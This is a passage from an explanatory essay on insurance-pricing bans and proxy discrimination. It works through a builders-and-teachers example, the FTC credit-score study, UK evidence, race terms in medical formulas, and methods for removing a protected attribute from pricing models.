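The ban also widened the gap between insurers' prices for the same kind of customer. Before it, their quotes were within about 2% of one another. Afterwards, someone without the trait, and in neither of the groups that Wang and Chen tracked, would pay $537 at the first insurer, $466 at the second and $387 at the third. Each insurer spread the cost of the trait over its own customers, and the first had far more customers with the trait.

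Customers would presumably notice the differences in price. Someone in neither group who had the trait would also pay $387 at the third insurer, but would cost it about $605. The more such customers it attracted, the more money it would lose, until it raised its prices. Wang and Chen warn that customers may switch, but they did not simulate this, so their figures cover only the first round of prices. In many health insurance markets, insurers with healthier customers must pay insurers with sicker customers, which reduces this problem.

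Helping one group can also harm another. In a second simulation, the trait was more common in the protected group but less common in a different group. Credit scores may work this way, since some minority groups tend to have lower scores while older drivers tend to have higher ones. The ban again roughly halved the protected group's disadvantage. But the other group, which had been paying 1% less than everyone else, now paid 15% more. Comparing prices only for the protected group would have missed this harm.

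### When removal hurts the people it was meant to help

Some American cities and states forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job applications, to give people with records a fairer chance. Many supporters also expected the rule to reduce racial inequality, because Black men are more likely to have records. Agan and Starr (2018) tested this expectation in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* by sending about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such rules took effect. The applicants were young men with similar qualifications, whose names suggested they were Black or white.

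When employers could ask about criminal records, applicants without one were 63% more likely to get a call back. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more calls than similar Black applicants before the rule and 43% more afterwards.

Agan and Starr think employers who could no longer see criminal records guessed from race instead, and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates. Even accurate guesses would have hurt some people. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have records. Applicants with clean records look the same to an employer who can ask, whichever group they belong to. If the employer can't ask, every applicant from the first group seems three times as likely to have a record as one from the second, and men in the first group with clean records can no longer prove it.

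The experiment measured calls rather than jobs, and people read the applications, not a statistical model. A pricing model without access to race cannot make the same direct substitution. But the experiment shows why it matters to ask what a decision-maker will use once a signal is removed.

Removing race from medical formulas has helped patients in some cases and harmed them in others. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a formula in wide use from 2009 raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients. A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier, which can delay a place on the transplant waiting list. Inker and colleagues compared several formulas with direct measurements in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021).

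The old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, where a unit is one millilitre of blood filtered per minute, adjusted for body size. With the race term deleted, it underestimated their kidney function by 7.1 units. A new formula, refitted without race, gave estimates that were 3.6 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others. Refitting therefore roughly halved the error that deletion caused for Black patients, but increased the error for everyone else.

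The change had large benefits. American transplant centres had to recalculate the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 had gained credit for an average of about two years. The change may also harm some patients, since doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when a patient's kidneys seem weak.

The case for removing race is even stronger for lung tests. Older formulas assumed that Black people normally have smaller lung capacity, so a Black patient's poor result could be classed as healthy. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) found that formulas without race predicted symptoms, illness and death about as well as formulas with it, but estimated that the change could raise disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion a year and reduce payments to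 white veterans by about $0.5 billion.

Removing race from cancer predictions has had worse results. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors*, Khor and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 California patients treated for colorectal cancer. Among patients whose cancer returned, the model without race and ethnicity wrongly classed 12% of Hispanic patients and 3.1% of white patients as low-risk. With race and ethnicity included, the figures were 9.2% and 7.9%. The gap narrowed partly because the model missed more recurrences among white patients. The margins of error were wide, at several percentage points either way.

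Removing race from a predictive model can harm people whose risk the model then underestimates. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used data on 77,836 adults to predict who would develop colorectal cancer. A family history of the disease was less predictive for Black participants than for white ones, probably because their family histories were recorded less reliably. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

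The consequences of being rated high-risk explain these results. An insurer charges high-risk people more, so removing a trait that predicts high risk lowers the price for people who have it. A screening programme offers high-risk people help, so removing such a trait may deny them that help. In the kidney and lung formulas, the race term made Black patients look *healthier*, so removing it gave more of them access to treatment or payments.

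### What a cost estimate should record

An estimate of what a ban costs should give the error added, who pays more, who pays less and who leaves the market. The earlier example, with 50 people who cost £200 and 50 who cost £800, shows why a single figure is not enough. The table compares each ban with accurate prices, assuming that insurers sell only full cover.

| Entry | Everyone must buy | People may go without |
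|---|---|---|
| Price under the ban | £500 | £800 |
| Error added for those insured | £300 per person | None |
| Who pays more | 50 low-risk people, £300 each | Nobody who stays |
| Who pays less | 50 high-risk people, £300 each | Nobody |
| Who leaves | Nobody | 50 low-risk people, who each lose cover worth £54 more than it cost |

An insurer can measure the error and the price changes by running both models on the same past customers. It should break the price changes down by income and by every group it can lawfully measure, not just the group the ban is meant to protect. It can roughly estimate how many customers will leave from what happened after past price rises. The estimate should include a range, since a small difference in how many low-risk people stay can decide whether anyone benefits. A hospital would record who gains or loses treatment instead of price changes, and an employer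 would record who gains or loses a job.

The insurer should also make the estimate for everyone who had cover before the ban. In the voluntary market above, every remaining customer costs £800 and pays £800. A test of the new prices on those customers would find no error, because everyone overcharged under the ban would have left.

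## How proxies bring the forbidden signal back

When an insurer obeys a ban by deleting the protected attribute and refitting its model, the model usually loses only part of the signal. The new weights on the remaining variables partly make up for the missing attribute.

### Builders and teachers

Suppose half of an insurer's drivers belong to group A and half to group B. Half are builders and half are teachers, and 80% of the builders and 20% of the teachers are in group A. A driver's expected cost is £400 a year, plus £200 for anyone in group A and £100 for any builder. An insurer that knows each driver's group and job can charge every driver their expected cost.

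Now a law forbids it to use the group. The best it can do with occupation alone is charge each driver the average cost of their occupation. Eight in ten builders cost £700 and two in ten cost £500, so builders pay £660. By the same arithmetic, teachers pay £440. These are unawareness prices, meaning prices from a model fitted without the protected attribute.

| Driver | Share of drivers | Expected cost | Price without the group | Error |
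|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder in group A | 40% | £700 | £660 | £40 too little |
| Teacher in group A | 10% | £600 | £440 | £160 too little |
| Builder in group B | 10% | £500 | £660 | £160 too much |
| Teacher in group B | 40% | £400 | £440 | £40 too much |

Builders now pay £220 more than teachers, although the job itself adds only £100 to the cost. They pay the other £120 because most builders are in group A, which costs more to insure, and even a builder in group B has to pay it.

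With the group in the model, drivers in group A pay £680 on average and drivers in group B pay £420, a gap of £260. Deleting the group narrows the gap to £132, with averages of £616 and £484. Because group A has more builders, a gap of £60 would remain even if builders paid only the £100 that their job adds. The other £72 is the forbidden signal, which returns because the job acts as a proxy for the group.

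Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear model with one yes-or-no variable, the rule is

fitted coefficient = true coefficient + group effect × difference in group shares,

which here gives 100 + 200 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 220. With more variables, the last term becomes the change in the chance of belonging to group A that goes with being a builder when the other variables stay the same.

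The borrowed part is zero if the group has no effect on cost, or if both occupations have the same share of group A. It can also be negative. If 20% of builders and 80% of teachers were in group A, the coefficient would be 100 − 120 = −20, and builders would pay £20 less than teachers despite having the riskier job.

The model uses occupation as a proxy for the forbidden signal because doing so improves its predictions. Charging builders £600 and teachers £500 would reflect the job alone and raise the same total as the unawareness prices, but the mean squared error would be 10,000 squared pounds instead of 6,400. A fitting procedure that minimises error will therefore produce the unawareness prices unless someone prevents it.

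Economists have studied the same problem in variables such as postcodes and credit scores. Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) proposes a way to remove the predictive power a variable gets from its correlation with a protected attribute and keep the rest. But this requires data on the protected attribute, as City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) points out.

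### Proxy discrimination needs no intent

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, by the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), counts a neutral practice as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the firm comes at least partly from the extra harm it does to a protected group. Of the £132 gap between the groups, £60 is ordinary disparate impact, because building work is riskier and group A does more of it. The other £72 exists only because occupation helps reveal a person's group.

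Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the difference with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for harmful BRCA variants, and its members are more likely than other people to come from families with the related cancers. If the model already included each applicant's genetic information, adding group membership would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for that information.

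The surcharge also falls mainly on Black applicants. But adding race to the model would probably leave membership just as predictive, assuming that factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The surcharge is therefore proxy discrimination based on genes and ordinary disparate impact based on race.

Intent used to be central to the idea. The classic case was redlining, in which American banks and insurers that could no longer openly refuse Black customers avoided Black neighbourhoods *because* of who lived there. An insurer that fits a model to past claims needs no such motive. It may know that a variable predicts claims without knowing that it does so by revealing a banned trait. The builders' insurer can charge them the extra £120 without anyone there thinking about group A.

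This matters where the law does restrict disparate impact, as in American employment and housing. A firm there can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, although it may still lose if a less harmful alternative would meet the same need. A proxy variable can easily pass the first part of that test because it predicts the outcome.

### Why more data makes the reconstruction better

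The unawareness price in the example can be written as

400 + 100 (for a builder) + 200 × P(A | occupation),

where P(A | occupation) is the chance that a driver with that occupation is in group A. That chance is 0.8 for builders and 0.2 for teachers. The model never calculates it as a separate step, but its prices are the same as if it had.

Adding more variables can push the estimated chance that a driver belongs to a particular group towards 0 or 1. Suppose the insurer adds shopping and location data that have no effect on crashes but, together with occupation, identify each driver's group with 95% certainty. The average gap between the groups rises from £132 to £222, close to the £260 gap the ban was meant to stop. Every added variable is permitted, and each makes the model more accurate.

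More flexible models can infer group membership even when no single variable is correlated with it. Suppose builders and teachers are equally likely to be in group A, as are city and country residents. But 90% of city builders and country teachers are in group A, compared with 10% of country builders and city teachers. A pricing model with one multiplier for occupation and another for location would miss this pattern. A model that can treat each combination separately, such as a decision tree, would find it and charge for it. Checking each variable separately for correlation with the group would not reveal the problem.

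Prince and Schwarcz conclude that this kind of proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the banned trait holds predictive information that permitted data cannot capture more directly. They argue that deleting the obvious proxies makes the model rely on less obvious ones. In their example, a model without genetic test results or family history could still use viewing habits, spending and location.

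How much of the forbidden signal proxies bring back depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. The mutation for Huntington's disease causes the illness, so no other fact can replace it, and more data will only improve a model's guess about who carries it, perhaps by including visits to a support group's website. Sex, by contrast, predicts crashes partly because it correlates with careful driving, which insurers have found hard to measure. If a device in the car records sudden braking, clues to the driver's sex may add less to a model's predictions. More data can therefore make proxies for a banned trait less useful, but only if the data measure the real cause better than the trait does.

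The return of a forbidden signal through proxies may be inevitable, but its strength depends on how many variables an insurer can use. American health insurers may use only four variables to price individual policies, so they have little from which to reconstruct a diagnosis. A car insurer with hundreds of variables has much more information from which to reconstruct a forbidden trait.

### How much credit scores borrow from race

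The best-known attempt to measure a proxy effect in real insurance data is *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report Congress ordered from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The agency's staff combined car insurance policies from 2000 and 2001 with the customers' credit scores and government data on race. The five companies that supplied the policies together had 27% of the market.

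Both conditions for borrowing were present. Among Black customers, 26% fell in the lowest tenth of scores and 3% in the highest. For Hispanic customers, the figures were 19% and 5%. The groups also differed in risk. After adjusting for rating variables other than credit, insurers paid out 43% more on collision cover for Black customers than for white customers, and 33% more for Hispanic customers.

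The staff then compared models with and without race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. Adding credit scores to a model without those three variables raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10%. Using the score weights from a model that included the variables raised it by 8.9%. The difference of 1.1 percentage points, about a ninth of the scores' effect, came from the scores acting as a proxy for the three variables. For Hispanic customers the rise was 4.2% without the controls and 3.5% with them, so the proxy effect was about a sixth of the total. In the builders-and-teachers example, it was more than half.

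The size of this proxy effect varied with the type of cover. There was none in cover for damage to other people's property, because Black and Hispanic customers did not cost significantly more than white customers. The effect was largest in comprehensive cover, which includes theft. Customers in the lowest tenth of scores seemed 95% riskier than those in the highest tenth without the controls, and 74% riskier with them. The FTC may have overestimated this effect because it measured each area's risk from crash claims, which are a poor guide to theft. Race may therefore have been standing in for areas where more cars are stolen.

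Like credit, the area's risk and the length of time a customer had been with the company acted partly as proxies. Adding the area's risk raised the predicted risk of Hispanic customers by 3.3% without the controls but by only 2.2% with them, so about a third of that increase came from the proxy effect.

Although the proxy effect was small, most of the 10% rise for Black customers remained after the controls, and that remainder is ordinary disparate impact. The FTC could not explain why credit predicts claims. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers, or people with poor credit may drive more miles or be more willing to claim for small losses. FTC staff also tested whether people with poor credit maintain their cars less well, but credit predicted claims almost as strongly for new cars as for old ones.

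The FTC also tried to build a score that predicted well and narrowed the racial gap. It fitted one version with controls for race and another on white customers only, but neither met both aims. That is what one would expect if only a ninth of the gap comes from the score acting as a proxy for race, since removing that part leaves most of the gap in place.

### The objections to the credit study

Consumer groups attacked the report on the day it came out. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its own findings on race.

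The more damaging criticism came from inside the FTC. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that insurers had volunteered the data from an industry-sponsored study. She thought the FTC should have used its power to compel companies to hand over records. Some companies in the study refused to share their data, and the records that did arrive had no company names, so the staff could not check whether anyone had selected them to give a favourable result. Poor and minority customers were also under-represented, which the staff corrected for by weighting. Harbour thought it was unclear whether the true proxy effect was larger.

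One flaw she lists probably did make the estimate too small. The staff sometimes had to guess a customer's race from the make-up of the census block, and identified many Hispanic customers by surname. If the recorded race is often wrong, controlling for it removes only part of the score's predictive power that comes from race, and the rest looks like the score's own effect. The weak measure of theft risk makes the estimate too large, so the net error is hard to judge.

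Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, also noted that the insurers had chosen to take part, but thought the analysis countered the idea that scores worked *mainly* as a proxy for race. That seems right, because the part of the effect that comes from acting as a proxy would have to be several times larger than the FTC estimated to make up most of the total. The exact figures of 1.1 and 0.7 points deserve much less confidence, and they describe scores from about 25 years ago.

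Credit scores still correlate with race. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), a campaign group, cites a 2022 Urban Institute study in which 41% of people in Black communities had subprime credit scores, compared with 17% in white communities. Insurers use different versions of these scores, and a correlation alone does not show how much a pricing model relies on credit as a proxy for race.

### Car insurance in Britain after the unisex rule

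Before the EU's unisex rule took effect, lawyers saw the risk that insurers would use proxies in place of sex. Pinsent Masons' *Test Achats*, a law firm's note to clients, warned that charging builders more because they crash more could be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men. Pricing by shoe size, a direct proxy for sex, would be unlawful. Indirect discrimination is the European term for disparate impact that the law restricts. Mondaq's *Guidelines on the practical impact of the Test-Achats judgment* explains that an insurer can justify it if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary.

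The European Commission's test is whether a variable is a true risk factor in its own right. This rules out shoe size, but it allows an occupation like the one in the example, because the job really does add £100, even though the insurer charges £220 for it. The test restricts which variables an insurer may use without limiting how much weight each one gets.

Insurers seem to have relied more on other variables, including occupation, after the ban. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* attributes this finding to an AA survey of premiums. In the same survey, premiums for women aged 17 to 22 rose by about 12%, while those for men of that age hardly changed.

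According to the article, Fitch, a credit rating agency, considers occupation an indicator of driving habits and not a proxy for sex. Fitch relied on a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, who were mostly men, got cheaper quotes than some nurses, and mobile disco owners paid the most, presumably because they drive late at night. This is reasonable evidence that occupation predicted risk independently of sex. But the survey was done before the ban, when insurers could still price by sex directly and needed no substitute, so it cannot show how the weight they gave occupation changed afterwards.

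Men still pay more for car insurance, with an average premium of £581 compared with £460 for women. These figures come from *Men pay £121 more for car insurance than women*, which draws on nearly 15 million enquiries on the comparison site MoneySuperMarket. It also reports that men were 84% more likely to work in jobs with an average premium of £500 or more, and over five times as likely to own a car that cost at least £1,000 to insure. The essay *Sheilas wheels within sheilas wheels* says that the gap was much wider a few years after the ban than before it, and attributes this to insurers putting more weight on mileage, past claims, convictions and occupation.

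These gaps are weak evidence of proxy discrimination. Powerful cars and high mileage cause claims whoever is driving, so part of the £121 must be ordinary disparate impact, like the £60 in the example. Removing sex from the model also cannot widen the gap by itself. If men cost insurers more than women with the same car, job and record, refitting the model on the same data without sex will narrow the difference in average prices. If the gap did widen, something else must have changed, such as the detail of the insurers' data or the mix of people buying cover.

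Better evidence would come from quotes for drivers who differ only in occupation. If the surcharge for a mostly male job jumped when the ban took effect, while that job's claims stayed the same relative to other jobs, insurers had probably started using the job as a stand-in for sex.

### Postcodes and ethnicity

British insurers price by postcode, and some postcodes have far more residents from ethnic minorities than others. The charity Citizens Advice has estimated that people from minority backgrounds pay about £307 more a year for car insurance. The estimate was based on 20,495 people who had sought debt advice. It adjusted for sex, age, income and disability, but not for where people lived or what they claimed. In *What to do about Discriminatory Pricing?*, the charity argued that insurers must explain and justify unequal outcomes or risk breaking the law on indirect discrimination.

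Staff at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, later had much better data. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. They had no record of customers' ethnicity, so they used census figures for each customer's neighbourhood, an area of about 1,000 to 3,000 people.

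Premiums and expected claims were both much higher in areas with more minority residents. After adjusting for expected claims, the customer's age, the type of area and features of the policy, the researchers found only a small difference in premiums. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority backgrounds, the difference was £28 on an average premium of £627, compared with almost £300 before the adjustments.

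This is good evidence that insurers were not adding a large extra margin in those areas. It is much weaker evidence about proxies, because the expected claims came from the insurers' own models. In the example of the builders and teachers, the insurer expects £660 in claims from a builder and £440 from a teacher, and charges exactly that. If a researcher adjusted those prices for the insurer's expected claims in the same way, the difference between groups A and B would be zero, even though £72 of the original gap is borrowed.

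Comparing premiums with actual claims would not settle the matter either. Group A costs £680 on average and pays £616, so it pays too little as a whole, and the comparison would give no sign of overcharging. In the FTC's data, too, claims were a higher share of premiums for Black customers (80%) than for white customers (62%) across the four main types of cover. The people who lose most from a proxy are those it misclassifies, such as the builders in group B, and their losses can't be seen in a group average.

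Barakov and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, and did not examine why risk differs between areas. Insurers had told the regulator that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it in pricing, and the builders' insurer could truthfully say the same about group A.

### When a variable predicts within every group

Insurers can rebut the charge that a variable is only a proxy for group membership by showing that it still predicts claims within each group. The FTC ran this test on credit scores and found that Black customers with lower scores generally cost insurers more than Black customers with higher scores, as did their Hispanic, Asian and white counterparts. The pattern was uneven in the smaller groups, but it was enough for the FTC to reject the idea that scores predict claims *solely* by revealing race.

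The reply shows that a variable has some predictive power of its own, but the insurer may still give it the wrong weight, as four versions of the example make clear.

| Version of the example | What being a builder adds within each group | What the refitted model charges for it | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job has no effect on cost | £0 | £120 | £120 |
| The original | £100 | £220 | £120 |
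| The group has no effect on cost | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| Both jobs have the same share of group A | £100 | £100 | £0 |

Occupation passes the insurers' test in every version except the one where the job has no effect. But in the original version, a builder still pays more than twice what the job adds. The reply is a complete answer only when the insurer's charge for the variable matches the difference the variable makes among people of the same group.

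An insurer that relies on this reply also has to test the right groups. A credit score that predicts claims both among Black customers and among white customers could still be a proxy for some other protected trait, such as disability. Prince and Schwarcz cite a study, which Schwarcz co-wrote, that tested whether one insurer's credit scores were a proxy for income and found that they were not, but such a finding covers only the trait tested.

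Even a complete answer would not resolve the objection from patterned inequality, because the £60 that comes from the job alone also widens the gap between the groups.

The insurer needs to know who belongs to which group to compare the two amounts. British car insurers do not record ethnicity, so they cannot use their own data to make that comparison for postcodes.

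## Methods for removing the signal from a pricing model

If the insurer of builders and teachers deletes the group from its model, some of the signal remains. Other methods remove some or all of what remains, but they reduce accuracy more than deletion does, and most of them require data on each driver's group. Accuracy here is measured by the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between a driver's price and expected cost.

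### Deleting variables and approving variables

Deleting the group is the weakest method, but also the easiest, because the insurer needs no data on who is in group A. Machine-learning researchers call it fairness through unawareness. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) matches it to laws that forbid only the direct use of a trait, such as the EU's unisex rule. In the example, deletion leaves a gap of £132 between the groups and a typical error of £80.

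The insurer can also delete variables it suspects are proxies. To find them, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends putting the protected attribute back into the model and checking whether the other coefficients change. Here the surcharge for builders would drop from £220 to £100, so occupation was acting partly as a proxy. A cruder check measures how well the permitted variables predict the group, but this shows only that they could act as proxies in the pricing model, not that they do. Both checks require data on which customers belong to the group, at least for a sample.

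If the insurer deletes occupation too, it has nothing left to sort drivers by and charges everyone £550. The gap disappears, but the typical error rises to about £136, because prices no longer reflect the £100 that building work really adds. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples that help show when deletion is sensible. A customer's native language may reveal ethnicity and tell an insurer almost nothing else about claims, so dropping it loses little useful information. Diabetes may also be more common in some ethnic groups, but it raises medical costs whoever has it.

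A legislature can instead list the variables that insurers may use, as the Affordable Care Act and California's Proposition 103 do. A list keeps out proxies that nobody suspects, and the insurer again needs no data on the group. But a list may let insurers decide how much weight each variable gets. If a regulator approves occupation because building work is risky, builders still pay £660. The European Commission's test for a true risk factor has the same weakness.

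### Fitting with the attribute, then averaging it out

Builders pay an extra £100 for their job and an extra £120 because most of them are in group A. To remove the £120 but keep the £100, the insurer must include group membership when it fits the model. It then calculates two prices for every driver, one as if the driver were in group A and one as if the driver were in group B, and charges the average. The model prices a builder at £700 in A and £500 in B, so every builder pays £600. Every teacher pays £500, so the £100 difference for the job remains.

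With Y for the claim cost, X for the permitted facts and D for the protected attribute, the three prices are:

- Best-estimate price: μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]
- Unawareness price: μ(X) = E[Y | X] = Σ μ(X, d) × P(d | X)
- Discrimination-free price: h(X) = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d)

Each sum runs over the possible groups d. The last two prices differ only in their weights. P(d | X) is the chance that someone with characteristics X belongs to group d, so under deletion a builder's price gives 80% of the weight to the group A figure. P*(d) is the same for every customer. The insurer can choose these weights, and usually sets them to each group's share of its customers, which here is one half.

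According to Lindholm and colleagues, who named the resulting price and defined it in terms of probability, Pope and Sydnor proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011. In the example, it cuts the gap between the groups to £60, all of which comes from group A having more builders. The typical error rises to £100, and every driver's price is wrong by exactly that amount, because group membership makes a £200 difference and the insurer charges everyone half of it.

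Averaging out can also leave an insurer short of money. This doesn't happen with the prices of £600 and £500, which still bring in £550 on average, because the effects of group and job add together. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health portfolio in which the effects are not additive. It has 112 claims, women claim more often than men, and women make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. If the insurer deletes sex from the model, each smoker pays for 0.229 claims and each non-smoker for 0.176. Averaging sex out instead changes these figures to 0.200 and 0.184. Women's share of the total bill is 53.6% at best-estimate prices, 47.8% after deletion and 45.7% after averaging.

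The new prices cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims. The insurer can make up the difference by adding the same amount to every price or by raising every price by the same percentage. It can also give the women's figure a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8%, their actual share. None of these corrections makes smoking a proxy for sex.

Compared with deletion, averaging out tends to lower premiums for whichever group costs more when other facts are equal. That group may not be a disadvantaged one; in car insurance, it could well be young men. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reflect past injustices and is not meant to correct them.

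The method also depends on the data. An insurer cannot price a man with a degree from a girls' college, for example, so it has to guess the price or drop the variable. If it has recorded the protected attribute badly, other variables may still act as proxies for the part it missed. Removing the signal is harder when there are several protected attributes. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) handles them by changing the probabilities behind the price instead of the pricing rule, and combines the results for different attributes into one compromise, called a barycentre.

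### Forcing equal average prices

Some people will object to the remaining £60. If the insurer may use only occupation to set prices, it has to charge everyone £550 to remove the £60, because any surcharge on builders falls mostly on group A.

If the insurer may use the group when it sets prices, it can reduce the typical error slightly, from £136 to £130. It starts from the best-estimate prices, takes £130 off for everyone in group A and adds £130 for everyone in group B, so both groups pay £550 on average. But a builder now pays £570 in group A and £630 in group B, which is the kind of difference the ban was meant to stop.

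More refined methods have the same drawback. In *What is fair?* (2024), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues simulated a health portfolio in which the women averaged 35 years old and the men 45. To stop age from revealing sex, they treated every woman as five years older and every man as five years younger. A woman of 35 and a man of 45 then paid the same, while a woman and a man who were both 40 could pay different prices. Adjusting by sex is sometimes reasonable, as with waist-to-hip ratio, whose normal range differs between women and men. The age adjustment has no such justification, because it came from the portfolio's mix of customers, and an insurer with a different mix would need a different adjustment.

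The age adjustment's effect on accuracy was just as arbitrary. Best-estimate prices had an average squared error of 100, all of it due to chance. The error was 197 after deletion, 218 after averaging out and 163 with the adjusted ages. When Lindholm and colleagues swapped the average ages of the women and men, the error was still 197 after deletion but rose to 291 with the age adjustment.

| Method | Builder pays | Teacher pays | Gap between groups | Typical error | Data on the group |
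|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the group | £700 in A, £500 in B | £600 in A, £400 in B | £260 | £0 | To fit the model and to quote |
| Delete the group | £660 | £440 | £132 | £80 | None |
| Approve occupation | £660 | £440 | £132 | £80 | None |
| Average the group out | £600 | £500 | £60 | £100 | To fit the model |
| Delete occupation too | £550 | £550 | £0 | £136 | To check for proxies |
| Equalise averages by using the group | £570 in A, £630 in B | £470 in A, £530 in B | £0 | £130 | To fit the model and to quote |

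An insurer can also stop between these points. Suppose it takes the prices after deletion, subtracts t pounds from each builder's price and adds t pounds to each teacher's. The gap becomes 132 − 1.2t and the average squared error becomes 6,400 + t². Averaging out corresponds to t = 60, and the flat price to t = 110. The first £10 adds about 60p to the typical error (the square root of the average squared error), while the last £10 before the flat price adds about £8. An insurer that doesn't need to close the gap entirely can therefore narrow it with little loss of accuracy.

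*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026), the newest actuarial work on this trade-off, studies it in general. The paper divides pricing into sorting customers into classes, setting a price for each class and moving money between classes. It proves that an insurer can charge everyone their exact expected cost only if the classes differ in their mix of protected groups by at least a certain amount. Making the classes more alike than that always makes prices less accurate. In the example, the insurer would need four classes, each containing drivers from one group only, to charge exact expected costs.

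Hansen and colleagues also show that two sets of classes can have equal differences in group mix between classes, yet require very different losses of accuracy to give a group the same relief. A regulator who capped that difference would therefore make some insurers give up much more accuracy than others. The Hansen framework starts from known individual risk prices, so in practice an insurer would also face estimation errors.

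### Collecting the attribute in order to ignore it

To average the group out, the insurer has to know which group each past customer belonged to, but not a new customer's group, because every builder gets the same quote. Lindholm and colleagues showed in 2024 that the insurer can even fit a model that never takes the group as an input, by giving each past customer a weight of P(d) / P(d | X). Builders in group A then count 0.625 times each and builders in group B count 2.5 times, which balances the two groups and gives an average cost of £600 per builder. The insurer still needs to know customers' groups, at least for a representative sample, to calculate the weights.

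Insurers can usually collect data on customers' sex easily, and EU insurers may lawfully store it. Data on religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation is much harder to collect. Customers may find the questions intrusive or answer them untruthfully, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that the law often restricts collecting such data. Some organisations estimate race from names and addresses instead, which introduces its own errors.

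If only some customers say which group they belong to, the insurer can use their answers without discarding everyone else's records. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that estimates a price for each possible group and also predicts the group of customers who gave no answer. On simulated data it was clearly more accurate than a network trained only on complete records, especially when most of the answers were missing. The insurer uses the predictions only to fit the model, though some customers who declined to answer may object to that too.

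Another approach keeps customers' true sensitive attributes from the insurer. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a method in which a trusted third party receives the attributes after some have been randomly altered. With two groups, A and B, each record might have a 90% chance of being true and a 10% chance of showing the other group. Nobody can then be sure of any one person's group. A record of "A" is nine times as likely for someone in A as for someone in B, and a standard called local differential privacy limits that ratio.

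The insurer sends the third party its customers' other details and their claims. The third party fits one pricing model per group, averages the results and sends back the prices.

The prices would be wrong if the third party treated the false records as true. In the builders-and-teachers example, averaging out with 10% false records gives prices of £628 and £472. Builders would pay £156 more than teachers instead of £100 more, so nearly half of the £120 that deletion adds to the gap would remain.

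Because the third party knows how often records are false, it can correct for them. When it fits the model for group A, it gives each customer recorded as A a weight of 1.125 and each customer recorded as B a weight of −0.125. It swaps these weights for group B. On average, the negative weights cancel the effect of the false records, and the prices return to £600 and £500. If only 70% of the records are true, the weights become 1.75 and −0.75. These larger weights magnify chance differences between customers, so stronger privacy makes the prices less reliable.

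Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 customers they simulated and on 1,338 simulated patient records from a machine-learning textbook, adding the false entries themselves. In the customer simulation, accuracy fell slightly when the share of true records dropped from 90% to 80%, and much more when it dropped to 70%. If the third party does not know the share, it can estimate it from customers whose other details make their group almost certain. Underestimating the share did more harm than overestimating it.

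These tests show that the calculation works on small, simulated datasets, but not that customers would trust the third party or that a regulator would accept the method. Someone must still ask customers for the attribute, unless the customer's own device alters the answer before sending it. The method does not help where the law forbids asking at all.

### A rival can take the teachers

Averaging out also exposes the insurer to competition. Builders cost £660 on average and pay £600, while teachers cost £440 and pay £500. A rival that charges by occupation alone can offer teachers £450 and make £10 on each. The first insurer keeps the builders and loses £60 on each until it raises their price to £660, the price they would have paid after simple deletion.

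The rival can obey a ban on using the group, because it never looks at the group. An EU insurer that averaged sex out of its prices would face this problem, since its competitors may lawfully give true risk factors whatever weight their models produce. A firm that wants to go beyond deletion therefore needs either a law that limits how all insurers weight permitted variables or customers who are slow to switch. Even with such a law, teachers might buy less cover where they have a choice.

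### Why a discrimination-free price can fail fairness tests

Machine learning researchers often judge a system by comparing its results for different groups. Their three main tests apply to insurance as follows.

- Demographic parity: the distribution of prices is the same in every group.
- Equalised odds: among customers with the same claims, the distribution of prices is the same in every group.
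- Predictive parity: among customers who pay the same price, the distribution of claims is the same in every group.

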